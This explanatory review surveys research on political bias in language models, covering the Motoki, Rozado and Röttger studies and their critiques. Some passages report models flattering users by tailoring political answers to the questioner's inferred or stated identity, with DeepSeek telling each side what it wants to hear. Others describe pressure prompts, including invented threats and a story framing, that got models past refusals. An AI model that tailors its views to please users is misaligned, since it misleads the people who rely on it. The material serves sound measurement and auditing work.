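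They also misread the constant as "average disagreement". It is the default answer that the line predicts when the persona strongly disagrees with a statement. Where the slope is close to zero, as for the average Republican, the constant mostly reflects the average default answer across all statements.

The regression's significance tests depend on how closely the points follow the line. They treat the 62 averages as fixed numbers and leave out the uncertainty measured by the bootstrap. A very high significance level therefore shows that the pattern holds across the statements in this prompt, but does not show whether it would hold in a different prompt.

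### Placebo questions and other countries

The word "Democrat" could itself produce a high correlation with one party, whatever the questions. To check this, Motoki and colleagues had ChatGPT write politically neutral statements, such as one about whether people prefer to watch films at home or in theatres, and gave them to the same personas. On these statements, the default answers correlated strongly with both parties' answers, as the researchers had predicted.

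This placebo test has two weaknesses. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* that the researchers let the model write the neutral questions instead of using an outside list. Some of the statements it wrote are not obviously neutral, including one that people prefer a diverse and inclusive community. The test also could not have detected a tendency to match whichever party the prompt names first, because if Democrats and Republicans have the same answer to a question, a model that matches the first party also matches the second.

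The researchers then replaced the American parties with Brazilian and British ones. The default answers correlated at 0.97 with those of a Lula supporter and at 0.98 with those of a Labour supporter. They correlated more negatively with the answers of Bolsonaro and Conservative Party supporters than with those of the average Republican. Results were also similar on a scale from 0 to 10 and on the IDRLabs political coordinates test.

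These versions gave similar results, which suggests that the finding does not depend on American politics or on one questionnaire. But they all used the same method, in which the model gives its own answers and also impersonates two opposing political groups, so a distortion caused by that method could have appeared in all of them.

### Reversing the order of the parties

Colin Fraser tried the study's prompt on ChatGPT and found that the order of the parties distorted its answers, according to posts quoted in Birchtree's *Figuring out how to report on the fundamental chaos of LLMs*. He got the same result as the researchers when the Democrat came before the Republican, but when he swapped the two, ChatGPT agreed with the Republican more often. Overall, it agreed with whichever party came first 81% of the time.

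The layout of the prompt may explain this. The model writes its own choice, then the first party's, then the second party's. If it tends to repeat its first answer and then give a different one for contrast, its own choice will usually match the first party's. Shuffling the statements does not affect this tendency, because the parties stay in the same order within each statement.

In a made-up example, a model sides with the Democrat 85% of the time when the Democrat comes first and 23% of the time when the Democrat comes second. It therefore sides with the first party 85% of the time in one order and 77% in the other, which averages to Fraser's 81%. Averaged over both orders, it sides with the Democrat 54% of the time, a slight lean. A researcher who used only the first order would report 85%. With 1,000 independent answers, the standard error of that figure would be about one percentage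 point, but the researcher still couldn't detect the slight lean, because repeating a prompt doesn't remove the bias caused by its order.

Randomizing the order of the parties for each run would have been easy. Each party would have come first in about half of the 100 runs, and comparing the two groups would have revealed the problem.

Fraser's finding doesn't prove that the published correlations would have reversed, because he tested ChatGPT and the researchers had used an older model. AI Snake Oil nevertheless treats the study's finding as an artefact of the order of the parties, which goes further than the evidence supports. The researchers never varied that order, so their data cannot show how much of the 0.96 correlation comes from politics rather than layout.

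The study's full results contain another sign that the answers affected one another. The default answers were supposed to be free of any political role, so changing the parties named in the prompt should have made no difference beyond chance. But the default average for "the freer the market, the freer the people" was 1.62 when the prompt asked about Democrats and Republicans and 1.10 when it asked about Labour and the Conservatives, a gap of more than eight times its standard error. On supporting one's country right or wrong, the default average fell from 1.42 to 0.87. The researchers called such differences slight and a further reason to use the bootstrap. These differences are much too large to be due to chance, and the most likely cause is that the rest of the prompt influenced answers that the study treated as the model's own.

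A later experiment suggests that a pro-Democratic tendency can persist when the order is changed. *Persona Setting Pitfall* (2024) told models that they were both a Democrat who wanted more government services and a Republican who wanted fewer, presented the two identities in both orders, and averaged the results. GPT-4o and ChatGPT still favoured traits associated with Democrats over those associated with Republicans. The task differs from answering the Political Compass, so the result doesn't confirm the figure of 0.96, but it makes it less likely that order explains all of the lean found in such studies.

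### Sixty-two statements in one prompt

Fraser also found that the long prompt caused problems. According to AI Snake Oil, there was strong evidence that the model eventually lost track of the task and gave the same answer to every question.

Shuffling would have hidden this fault. If the model starts repeating one answer late in the list, shuffling puts different statements in that part on each run. Every statement then receives some meaningless answers, which look like random variation. Part of the spread that Motoki and colleagues attributed to the randomness of language models may therefore come from the length of their prompt. The meaningless answers would also affect their averages, and more runs would not remove them.

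Putting each statement in a separate conversation would have avoided this problem and kept earlier answers from influencing later ones, but it would have required 62 requests per run instead of one, or 186 with a separate request for each persona.

### What ChatGPT did when asked directly

In the study, ChatGPT took a side every time. AI Snake Oil reports a very different result when ChatGPT was asked for its opinion on the same 62 statements without the study's special format.

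| ChatGPT version | Refused | Answered directly | Gave a view after saying it had no opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52 (84%) | 5 (8%) | 5 (8%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 33 (53%) | 24 (39%) | 5 (8%) |

Narayanan and Kapoor counted a response as a refusal if ChatGPT gave no opinion or reported only a third party's view, such as that of economists. When they required a multiple-choice answer, both versions answered directly about 80% of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the study's prompt removed the remaining refusals because its strict output format resembled a request from another program, the kind of request OpenAI had probably trained the model to obey.

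The responses and their coding are published, so readers can check the counts. The study gives only one count per version, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between refusing 52 statements and refusing none is unlikely to be chance.

Given the refusals, the study's result concerns the option ChatGPT selects when the prompt leaves it little alternative, and most users do not ask for opinions in that way. The result could still be informative if a model's forced answers predict the slant of its ordinary responses, but the study did not test this.

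### Which model the study tested

Another objection, from AI Snake Oil, is that the researchers didn't test ChatGPT. They used text-davinci-003, a model available through OpenAI's programming interface. They reasoned that OpenAI described ChatGPT as based on its GPT-3.5 series, which includes text-davinci-003. The University of East Anglia, where Motoki works, likewise said the research used version 3.5.

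The two models are related, but OpenAI trained ChatGPT specifically for conversation, and the refusals above show how much that training could matter. The paper should have named the model it tested in its title and conclusions. This flaw limits what the study shows about ChatGPT, but the data on text-davinci-003 still have some value.

According to Pixel Envy's *Claims About ChatGPT’s Supposed Liberal Bias Are Wildly Overstated*, Narayanan called four of the flaws "independently" fatal: the older model, the prompt that bypassed refusals, the order of the parties and the length of the prompt. That is too strong for the first two, which limit the result to one model and one way of asking. The order of the parties is more damaging because it could itself have produced the correlation.

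### Whether the model can play a Democrat or a Republican

The study also relies on the model to describe the parties correctly. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study measuring political bias in ChatGPT*, Stuart Armstrong of the company Aligned AI pointed out that the study compares ChatGPT with "ChatGPT with a persona". If the model plays a persona badly, its ordinary answers can appear biased when they are not.

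Motoki and colleagues defended the personas by citing earlier research in which language models reproduced the answers of various groups. They also asked ChatGPT to define average and radical members of each party, and its definitions were sensible. In their plot of the 100 runs, Democrats were further left economically than Republicans.

The answers to individual statements were less convincing. In the main version of the test, the average Democrat persona agreed more than the average Republican persona that the rich are too highly taxed (averages of 1.50 and 1.06). On the scale from 0 to 10, the Democrat also agreed more that a freer market makes people freer (8.13 and 6.62). Most observers of American politics would expect the reverse in both cases. If the Republican persona mixes plausible and implausible answers, its correlation with the default answers will be close to zero for reasons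 unrelated to the model's own lean.

A test with professions raises the same doubt. The researchers asked the model to answer as a member of each of six occupations and compared the answers with those it gave as a Democrat and as a Republican. Surveys suggest that American soldiers and veterans lean Republican, but the model's answers as a soldier were closer to its Democratic ones. Its answers as a businessman were only slightly closer to its Republican ones. Motoki and colleagues took this as further evidence of a Democratic bias. It is also evidence that the model can't reliably impersonate people, which the main test requires it to do.

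Using surveys of real voters avoids the problem. AI Snake Oil noted that an earlier paper had already used them instead of the model's portrayal of the public.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) went further in a talk that October, hypothesizing that a chatbot's political bias does not exist independently of a population of users, since it depends on what people ask and how. If they are right, researchers need records of real conversations to determine whether a chatbot is biased in use, and AI companies mostly keep those records to themselves. Better questionnaires could not settle the question, although they could still show whether a chatbot's answers to fixed questions change.

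AI Snake Oil accepts that ChatGPT may express liberal views to users, but concludes that this paper provides little evidence of it. The order effect does not apply to the German and Dutch party questionnaires from early 2023, because their prompts did not ask the model to play opposing parties.

### The 2025 follow-up

The researchers do not seem to have answered Fraser or Narayanan and Kapoor directly, and their next paper does not cite them, but its design avoids several of the problems. In *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) gave GPT-4 a political quiz from Pew Research Center. They put only one persona in each prompt, so the order of parties could not influence the answers. They ran the quiz 200 times per persona and compared the answers with those from a nationally representative Pew survey of Americans.

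They also addressed what they call a "shortcoming" of the earlier paper, which had not shown that 100 runs were enough. They plotted the average answer after one run, two runs and so on up to 200. Some averages swung between left and right at first, but the averages generally settled after about 100 runs. The sampling noise was small by then, though the averages could still contain systematic error.

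In their main comparison, Motoki and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer as an average American. They fitted a line between its answers to 19 questions and those of left-wing Americans, whom they identified by warm feelings toward Joe Biden and cold feelings toward Donald Trump. The slope was 0.752, compared with 0.447 for the answers of the real average American. They concluded that GPT-4's average American is further to the left than the real one.

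The correlations do not support this conclusion. The square root of the share of variation that each line explains gives a correlation with left-wing Americans of about 0.73 for GPT-4 and about 0.80 for the real public. By correlation, the measure that the 2023 study emphasised, the real average American was slightly closer to the left than GPT-4 was.

The two measures disagree because GPT-4's answers varied much more from question to question than the public's averages did. Suppose 60% of Americans choose an option scored 1 and 40% choose one scored 0, so the public average is 0.6. A model that plays the average American may choose the majority's option on every run and average 1. Exaggerating the majority view makes the slope steeper even if the model has no preference for the left. The follow-up is better designed than the original, but its comparison with the public is therefore weak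 evidence of a left lean. It also measures how GPT-4 portrays the average American, since the researchers did not collect its default answers to the quiz. *Unveiling Biases in AI* (2025) also set out to compare ChatGPT with real people instead of relying on the model's own personas.

In the remaining tests, Motoki and colleagues used short essays instead of multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 wrote 20 essays on each of 19 themes from a general, a left-wing and a right-wing perspective, and another language model scored how similar they were in meaning. The general essays were closer to the left-wing ones on 13 themes and to the right-wing ones on four, with two ties. The size of government was among the themes where they leaned furthest left, and American military supremacy was among the four where they were closer to the right-wing essays.

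The researchers generated only one image per theme and perspective, so they could not tell how much a second image would have differed. ChatGPT refused to draw a right-wing perspective on racial equality, racial disparities and the acceptance of transgender people, but did not refuse any left-wing request. It produced all three refused pictures when the researchers asked for a story about an academic requesting such a picture, and for the picture to go with it.

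## Eleven political tests given ten times each to 24 models

Motoki and colleagues repeated one test 100 times on a single model. For *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado instead gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chatbots between December 2023 and January 2024, ten times each, for a total of 2,640 completed tests. Ten of the 11 tests showed a left lean. He also looked for the origin of this lean by testing models at an earlier stage of training and by training a model toward chosen political positions, but those experiments were much less conclusive.

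The chatbots included OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Twitter's Grok, and open models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen families. Rozado picked most of the tests because they ranked high in Google searches, but chose the Nolan Test and Eysenck's Political Test for their academic background.

### From a free answer to a score

Each question went to the model in a separate conversation. The prompt had an opening phrase, the question, the allowed answers and a closing phrase that pushed the model to choose, such as "I select the answer:". For every question, a script drew the opening from a list of 18 and the closing from a list of 28, for 504 possible combinations. The ten runs therefore differed in wording as well as in the model's random sampling. Varying the phrases kept any one of them from distorting a whole test, but all ten runs pushed the model to choose.

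Many replies were a few sentences long, so Rozado had GPT-3.5 match each one to an allowed answer or mark it as invalid. He checked 119 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-3.5 on 93% of them.

When a reply was invalid, the script repeated the question, up to ten times. After ten failures it left the question blank or, on the three tests that require every answer, picked one at random. It picked a random answer only 105 times in 96,240 questions. On average, 11% of replies were invalid, but the rate ranged from under 1% for one version of Gemini to 33% for GPT-4, which often replied that it had no political preferences.

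Repeating a question until the model answers removes refusals from the results. If a model declines to answer a statement nine times out of ten, there is a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that it will choose an option within ten tries. The completed test then contains an opinion that the model rarely gives. The scores reflect only the replies in which a model chose an option, which excludes a third of GPT-4's replies.

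Rozado also repeated the experiment without the closing phrase, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.1 and allowing longer replies. The share of invalid replies rose to 20%, but the chatbots' scores hardly changed, so the closing phrase probably did not cause the lean.

### Results by test

The table gives averages over the 24 chatbots. Negative numbers mean left or libertarian, but the midpoint is 50 on the two tests scored from 0 to 100.

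| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Political Compass Test | −3.69 economic, −4.19 social |
| Political Spectrum Quiz | −3.19 left to right; no significant lean on authority |
| Political Coordinates Test | −11.4 left to right, −22.5 libertarian to communitarian |
| Eysenck's Political Test | −11.7, toward social democrats and away from conservatives |
| World's Smallest Political Quiz | 33 of 100 on economic issues, 71 on personal issues ("progressive") |
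| Pew Political Typology Quiz | Left of centre |
| Ideologies Test | Hard right clearly apart from the other three ideologies |
| 8 Values Test | Closer to equality and progress than to markets and tradition |
| iSideWith, US edition | Closer to Democrats and Greens than to Republicans and Libertarians |
| iSideWith, UK edition | Closer to Labour and Liberal Democrats than to Conservatives |
| Nolan Test | Centrist; 57 of 100 on personal issues, no significant lean on economic issues |

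The models differed considerably. On the Political Coordinates Test, the standard deviation between models was 10.7 points, nearly as large as the average lean, so some probably scored close to the centre.

Rozado's significance tests compare the 24 averages with the neutral point. For the economic axis of the Political Compass, they put the odds that chance alone would produce such a lean at less than one in a billion. The direction of the lean is clear, but this figure overstates the evidence because the calculation treats the chatbots as 24 independent cases. Several belong to the same family, and some may have been trained on text that ChatGPT wrote.

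The Nolan Test is the exception. It had also rated ChatGPT moderate in Rozado's study a year earlier, so the result is unlikely to be due to sampling chance. Like the Nolan Test, the World's Smallest Political Quiz scores economic and personal issues separately, yet it put most of the same chatbots in its "progressive" region. The difference must come from the questions or the scoring, but Rozado did not identify the cause.

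### The spread over ten runs

Rozado measured the spread with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a model's ten scores divided by their average. The median for the chatbots was 6.7%. For a model at −3.69 on the economic axis, that is a standard deviation of about 0.25 points between runs. The average of ten such runs has a standard error of 0.08, so chance could not have moved a typical chatbot's average across the centre of that axis.

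The percentage is hard to interpret because it depends on where the scale's zero is. A score of 33 on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 2, has a coefficient of variation of 6%. On a scale from −100 to 100, the same result becomes −34 with a standard deviation of 4, and the coefficient doubles to 12%. Rozado took a median across tests with both kinds of scale, and a median doesn't show how much the least stable models varied.

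Rozado nevertheless used the figure to answer Röttger and colleagues, whose title asks whether such a test is a political compass or a "spinning arrow". He replied that his results pointed in a similar direction across runs, models and tests. This answers the charge of randomness well, but it doesn't address their objection to forcing models to choose, which he accepted as the more valid concern.

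### Base models near the centre

A chatbot starts as a base model, which learns only to continue text. Developers then make it an instruction-tuned model by training it on example conversations and often on feedback about its answers. If base models had no political lean, this later training would be the likely source of a chatbot's lean. Rozado gave the same 11 tests to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, and they scored close to the centre on most of the tests.

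Rozado also plotted an imaginary model that picked its answers at random, and the base models were mostly indistinguishable from it. About 42% of their replies were invalid, and when he checked 110 replies by hand, he agreed with GPT-3.5's reading of only 56% of them. The central scores could therefore mean that the base models have no lean or that the tests failed to measure one. Rozado called the result "suggestive but ultimately inconclusive".

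Later studies had the same problem. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), the base version of the open model OLMo answered "no" to all 1,222 questions. Faulborn and colleagues found that base models scored around zero overall, but the base version of Llama 2 7B scored moderately left with one opening phrase and far right with another. The instruction-tuned models they tested scored on the left with most phrasings.

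*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* more carefully compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each version answered questions from the 2022 survey of American voters five times with "support" listed first and five times with "oppose" first. The study dropped a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its base version always chose whichever option came first. The other base models mostly gave the same answer in both orders. The base versions of Falcon and Qwen scored near the political centre, and Llama's scored −1.73, between weak and strong Democrats. After instruction tuning, all three models scored around −2.75, close to the average strong Democrat at −3.06.

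The study concludes that the later training introduced the lean or greatly strengthened it. Its base models gave more stable answers than Rozado's, but stability under a change of order does not prove that they responded to the content. A model that habitually answered "support" would also give stable answers, and would produce a mixture of liberal and conservative positions, as these base models did.

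### Moving a model with modest data

Rozado's last experiment extended his earlier work on RightWingGPT. He made three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, including a new RightWingGPT, by fine-tuning it (training it further) on chosen examples.

| Version | Main material | Text snippets | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeftWingGPT | *The Atlantic*, *The New Yorker*, left-leaning authors | 34,434 | 7.6 million |
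| RightWingGPT | *National Review*, *The American Conservative*, right-leaning authors | 31,848 | 6.8 million |
| DepolarizingGPT | A think tank and a book that try to reconcile the two sides | 14,293 | 17.1 million |

All three training sets also included answers generated for the purpose by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The sets were small compared with the trillions of tokens used in a large model's original training. The first two versions moved left and right respectively, as intended, and DepolarizingGPT ended up closer to the centre. The experiment shows that fine-tuning could produce the lean found in commercial chatbots, but it does not establish that fine-tuning caused that lean.

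Developers could shift a model's politics without using openly political material. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with dry, defensible answers. Right-leaning answers moved the model to the right on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, and left-leaning answers moved it to the left. Training the model to prefer country music, or to prefer pop, indie and hip-hop, had a similar effect. This supports Rozado's suggestion that cultural norms in the training examples could unintentionally influence a model's answers to political questions.

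Fine-tuning can also change a model's political answers for non-political reasons. Kamal and colleagues found no difference between the effects of politically rich and neutral training data on Political Compass scores. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), models trained to favour different regions' teams gave more scattered political answers than before, but the models' answers were similar to one another. Rozado's result is stronger evidence of a political cause because LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT moved in opposite directions, which general disruption from fine-tuning would not explain.

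### Where the lean could come from

The original training text is one possible explanation. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three open base models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used language models to classify the documents. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6. In the smaller datasets used to turn OLMo into a chatbot, the factor was 4.5 to 6.3.

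The positions in the training data and the models' own positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, had an average correlation of 0.88. For the base version of OLMo, the correlation with its main dataset was 0.92. This version had not yet been trained on the chatbot data, so its positions must have come from the earlier text.

Each correlation rests on only eight issues, though, and the one for Pythia was not statistically significant. The datasets also resemble one another so closely that a model's positions would match almost any of them. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as an association. Changing the data and retraining the model would be a much better test of whether the data causes the model's positions.

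Their finding may differ from those of studies that found base models centrist because a weak lean is easy to miss. Ceron and colleagues collected 2,160 answers to each statement, from 72 versions of the prompt with 30 draws each, and still found a weaker signal in base models than in instruction-tuned ones. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) found a similar difference. In answers to neutral questions about the 2024 candidates, three base models were more positive about Biden than about Trump by an average of 0.127 on its sentiment scale, compared with 0.184 for their instruction-tuned versions. In *Quantifying Generative Media Bias* (2024), only instruction-tuned models showed a significant political shift when they wrote news articles. Most plausibly, the original training text gives models a mild lean and later training strengthens it.

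It is less clear which part of the later training does this. Developers often use human feedback to train a reward model, which then scores the chatbot's answers during training. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) found that all the open reward models it tested scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones. The same happened in 11 of 12 cases when the researchers trained reward models only on data about truth and falsehood, after removing explicitly political content. The effect can therefore arise without raters' political preferences. But reward models are usually built from language models already trained on the original text, so the lean could have come from that text.

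Deliberate choices by developers are the hardest explanation for the lean to test from outside. Rozado stressed that his results are not evidence that companies inject political views on purpose. He also considered whether other developers had copied ChatGPT's lean by training on its output, but doubted that this could explain every model. The lean is widespread. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, placed 96.3% of models in the left-libertarian quadrant.

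Grok's scores suggest that developers can produce a model that doesn't lean liberal. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models in role-play scenarios on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven averaged between 19 and 39, while Grok averaged −7.8, which was not significantly different from zero. The scores don't show whether xAI, Grok's developer, intended this result or which part of the training caused it.

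The tests could also create or exaggerate a lean. RightWingGPT's scores show that they do not push every respondent to the left, but the framing of a question still matters. Faulborn and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 agreed with the Political Compass statement that people who refuse available work should not expect society's support. It also agreed with an item from the World Values Survey, an established academic survey, that the government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone. Overall, GPT-3.5 leaned the same way on both tests, but more strongly on the Political Compass.

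Models may also adapt their answers to the person who seems to be testing them. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put 500 divisive survey questions to six models. When the person asking gave no introduction, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' on 70–77% of the questions. The share fell to 14–43% when the person claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to 85–93% when the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

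Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models, on a smaller set of questions, which answer the questioner wanted to hear. Even when the questioner gave no introduction, the models named the Democratic-leaning option 75% of the time. They infer that the models take an unidentified questioner for an academic who expects left-leaning answers. The experiment is strong evidence that models adapt to a stated identity, but weaker evidence about why they lean left without one, because a model with a left lean of its own might report its preferred answer as the one the questioner wants.

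### Four methods combined

A year after the first study, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) tested base models again, using methods that do not require a multiple-choice answer. It covered 20 chatbots and six base models, plus a left-wing and a right-wing fine-tuned model for contrast. Each model wrote 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 American topics and 15 comments on each of 290 public figures.

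The first method compared the vocabulary of these texts with that of speeches in the US Congress. Rozado collected 1,000 two-word phrases typical of Democrats, such as "gun violence", and 1,000 typical of Republicans, such as "illegal immigrants", and calculated which party's usage each model's writing resembled more. To check the method, he applied it to 48 news outlets, and the results correlated at 0.80 with published ratings of the outlets' slant. In the second method, GPT-4o mini labelled the policy recommendations as left, centrist or right. In the third, it rated how positive the comments about left-wing and right-wing figures were. The fourth method was to give the models the Political Compass Test and two other questionnaires, ten times each.

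The chatbots leaned left on average by all four methods. Every chatbot's vocabulary was closer to the Democrats', and every chatbot's recommendations were mostly left-leaning. The base models also leaned left, though more mildly, on the three methods based on written text. The questionnaires put the base models at the centre, even after Rozado added sample questions and answers to the prompt to show them what to do.

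This makes it more likely that the base models' centrist scores in the 2024 study were a failure of measurement. A model that would score −4 but answers at random half the time will average about −2, so incoherent answers can hide a lean. Rozado concluded that the original training text probably contains a slight lean. He was less sure that later training adds to it, because base models also write incoherently, and the other three methods could therefore understate their lean too.

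The four methods have different weaknesses, which makes their agreement on direction more convincing. Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" may be more common in everyday English, but that would not affect the ratings of public figures. GPT-4o mini may be slanted itself, but it was not used in the vocabulary comparison. The prompts for recommendations, including one about how the United States "could refine its policies", may lead to proposals for government action, but the questionnaires did not use them.

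Rozado also combined the four results into a ranking. Among the chatbots, Google's smallest Gemma model had the mildest lean, followed by Grok, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had the strongest. Before averaging the results, he converted each one to its distance from the average of the models tested, so the combined score only compares the models with one another, and a score of zero does not mean politically neutral. He cautioned that a different mix of methods might change the order.

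## What happens to the answers when the wording changes or the model may decline to choose

When a model avoided a question, Rozado's script asked again, up to ten times, until the model chose an option. In January 2024, Röttger and colleagues gave the Political Compass Test to ten chatbots with and without an instruction to choose, in ten nearly identical phrasings, and as a writing task. Most of the models avoided most of the statements when they could, and changing a word or two in the question moved a model's position by up to three points.

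### The twelve earlier papers

Röttger and colleagues reviewed twelve earlier papers, ten of which forced the model to pick one of the four options. One of the ten described forcing as giving the model "the freedom to manifest its inherent biases". Röttger and colleagues argue instead that a side the model takes only when forced is poor evidence of its own values.

The other two papers, by Feng and colleagues and by Thapa and colleagues, let the model answer in its own words and used a classifier to label each answer as agreement or disagreement. They also recorded the least left-wing positions for GPT-3.5. The forced-choice papers that scored it put it between about −7 and −3 on the economic axis, while Feng and colleagues put it at 0 and Thapa and colleagues, who tested in Bangla, at +2. Language could explain the +2 but not the 0. Feng and colleagues tested text-davinci-003 and got (0,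 −4), while the disputed 2023 study with 100 runs placed the same model around (−4, −4). The prompts differed in other ways too, but a four-point economic gap for the same model suggests that the answer format matters.

The review's estimate that six papers very likely ran each prompt only once, with a temperature above zero, seems too high. Its appendix shows that four of the eight papers with unreported settings repeated their tests between 10 and 100 times. Of the other four, three used a single set of answers that Rozado had collected, and the fourth was Hartmann and colleagues' study. Still, two of the best-known early results came from single runs. By the review's count, only three papers went beyond repetition and checked the prompt itself, for example with a new order or a paraphrase.

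### Answers with and without forcing

In the first experiment, Röttger and colleagues asked the model for its opinion on a statement and listed the four options, but did not tell it that it had to pick one. They counted an answer as valid if the model chose exactly one option. They then added four instructions of increasing force. In the mildest, they told the model to answer only with the option's label, and in the next, that it had to pick one. In the third, they added that the user would otherwise lose their job, and in the fourth, that the user's grandmother would also die.

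| Model | Valid answers without forcing | Effect of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, two versions | 0% | Few or no valid answers at any level |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 0% | At least 80.6% valid, rising with force |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 1 of 62 | At least 80.6% valid |
| Zephyr 7B | 0% | Most valid answers with the mildest instruction |
| Llama 2, three sizes | 6.5% to 45.2% | Complied with the first two instructions but not with the threats |
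| Mistral 7B, version 0.1 | 75.8% | 100% valid at every level |
| Mistral 7B, version 0.2 | 71.0% | Most valid answers with the mildest instruction |

Röttger and colleagues read 100 of the invalid answers from the unforced test. In 95 of them, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, but only six were outright refusals. The model argued for both sides in 63 answers and for one side in 22. An invalid answer can therefore still have political content that the test cannot score.

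The forcing experiment measured how often models chose an option, and it shows that the prompt determines which models a questionnaire can measure. Even GPT-4, which followed none of the four instructions here, gave valid replies about two thirds of the time in Rozado's tests, where the prompts instead ended in phrases such as "I select the answer:". The experiment did not compare the models' coordinates at each level of force, so it doesn't show that more pressure moves a model to the left or right.

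### Refusals by newer models

Many current systems still avoid taking sides. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) held 7,500 scripted conversations with six current systems. In most, the user first revealed a view on the topic, then asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda counted a reply as a refusal if the system gave no view of its own, even if it described both sides at length. As a control, Timoneda used a harmless question, whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

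| System | Refusals on abortion | Refusals on pineapple pizza |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 58% |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 1% |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | 27% |

All six systems took sides more often on pizza than on abortion, so their restraint on abortion is specific to the topic. The abortion figures include replies after pressure, while the pizza figures cover only the first reply, but this can't explain the gap because pressing for an answer should reduce refusals. Restraint also varies between political topics. DeepSeek, for example, mostly refused to take a position on abortion but usually took one on Catalan independence.

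These refusals make average scores hard to interpret. Timoneda points out that three very different systems could all average 5 on a scale from 0 (abortion illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). One always refuses and is given a 5 each time, one always gives a balanced answer, and one tells liberals and conservatives what each group wants to hear. DeepSeek looks moderate if its refusals count as 5, but when it did answer, it averaged 8.2 with strongly liberal users and 0.1 with strongly conservative ones.

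Changing the material a model is given can also change how often it refuses to answer. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer 83.6% of the questions on Switzerland's Smartvote questionnaire. The study also tested models on real Swiss referendum votes. Gemini refused to vote 98% of the time when given only a short German summary of each proposal, but 13% of the time when given the full official text, including the arguments for and against.

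Forced choice probably exaggerates how often models take a side more than it distorts which side they favour. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models the options "equal preference" and "depends" in questions about values. When stating their preferences, models chose one of these between 48% and 100% of the time, so a forced choice would have hidden much indifference. But in *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), which tested for social bias, a neutral option rarely changed the measured bias by more than 5 percentage points, and when models did commit to an answer, their preferences closely resembled the forced ones. Neither study used political questionnaires. Rozado's did, and removing the closing phrase from his prompts hardly changed the chatbots' scores.

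### Ten phrasings of the same question

Röttger and colleagues next changed only the opening question, keeping the statements, the options and the forcing instruction the same. For example, "What is your opinion on the following proposition" became "What is your view on the following proposition". They used the two models that had given the most valid answers, GPT-3.5 from November 2023 and Mistral 7B version 0.1. For each model, the table shows the two phrasings whose results were furthest apart, with the economic score first.

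| Model | Phrasing | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | "How do you perceive" | (−1.5, −1.9) |
| GPT-3.5 | "State your opinion on" | (−3.2, −4.4) |
| Mistral | "What is your perspective on" | (−3.6, −5.2) |
| Mistral | "How do you perceive" | (−6.0, −3.5) |

Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten phrasings, but each moved a straight-line distance of about 3 points within it, on a map 20 points wide. Röttger and colleagues note that this is further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the Political Compass website's map for 2020. The website placed the two candidates less than 3 points apart, so the comparison makes the movement sound larger than it was.

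The effect of a word is hard to predict. "Perceive" gave Mistral the more left-wing of its two economic scores but gave GPT-3.5 the less left-wing of its two, so researchers can't correct for a phrasing by subtracting a fixed amount.

The answers to single statements were less stable than the overall position. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when prompted for its "thoughts" and disagreed when prompted for its "view". Across ten phrasings, its answers fell on both sides of 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral's did on 14. Two phrasings chosen at random would disagree less often. If nine phrasings agree and one differs, 9 of the 45 possible pairs conflict, and if the phrasings split evenly, 25 do. Two random phrasings would therefore put GPT-3.5 on opposite sides of about 5 to 13 statements.

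Röttger and colleagues ran all of these tests at temperature zero, so the coordinates moved because the wording changed, not because of random sampling. Commercial services can vary slightly even at that setting, which leaves a little doubt about GPT-3.5. But the researchers ran Mistral on their own hardware, and its coordinates moved just as far.

Temperature zero can also exaggerate a wording effect, because it hides how close the answers were in probability. If a model has a 52% chance of agreeing under one phrasing and 48% under another, its answer flips, although the average over many runs at temperature 1 would barely move. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* examined these probabilities, and in one example Llama 3.1 8B's more likely answer changed from "no" to "yes" between two phrasings with roughly the same meaning.

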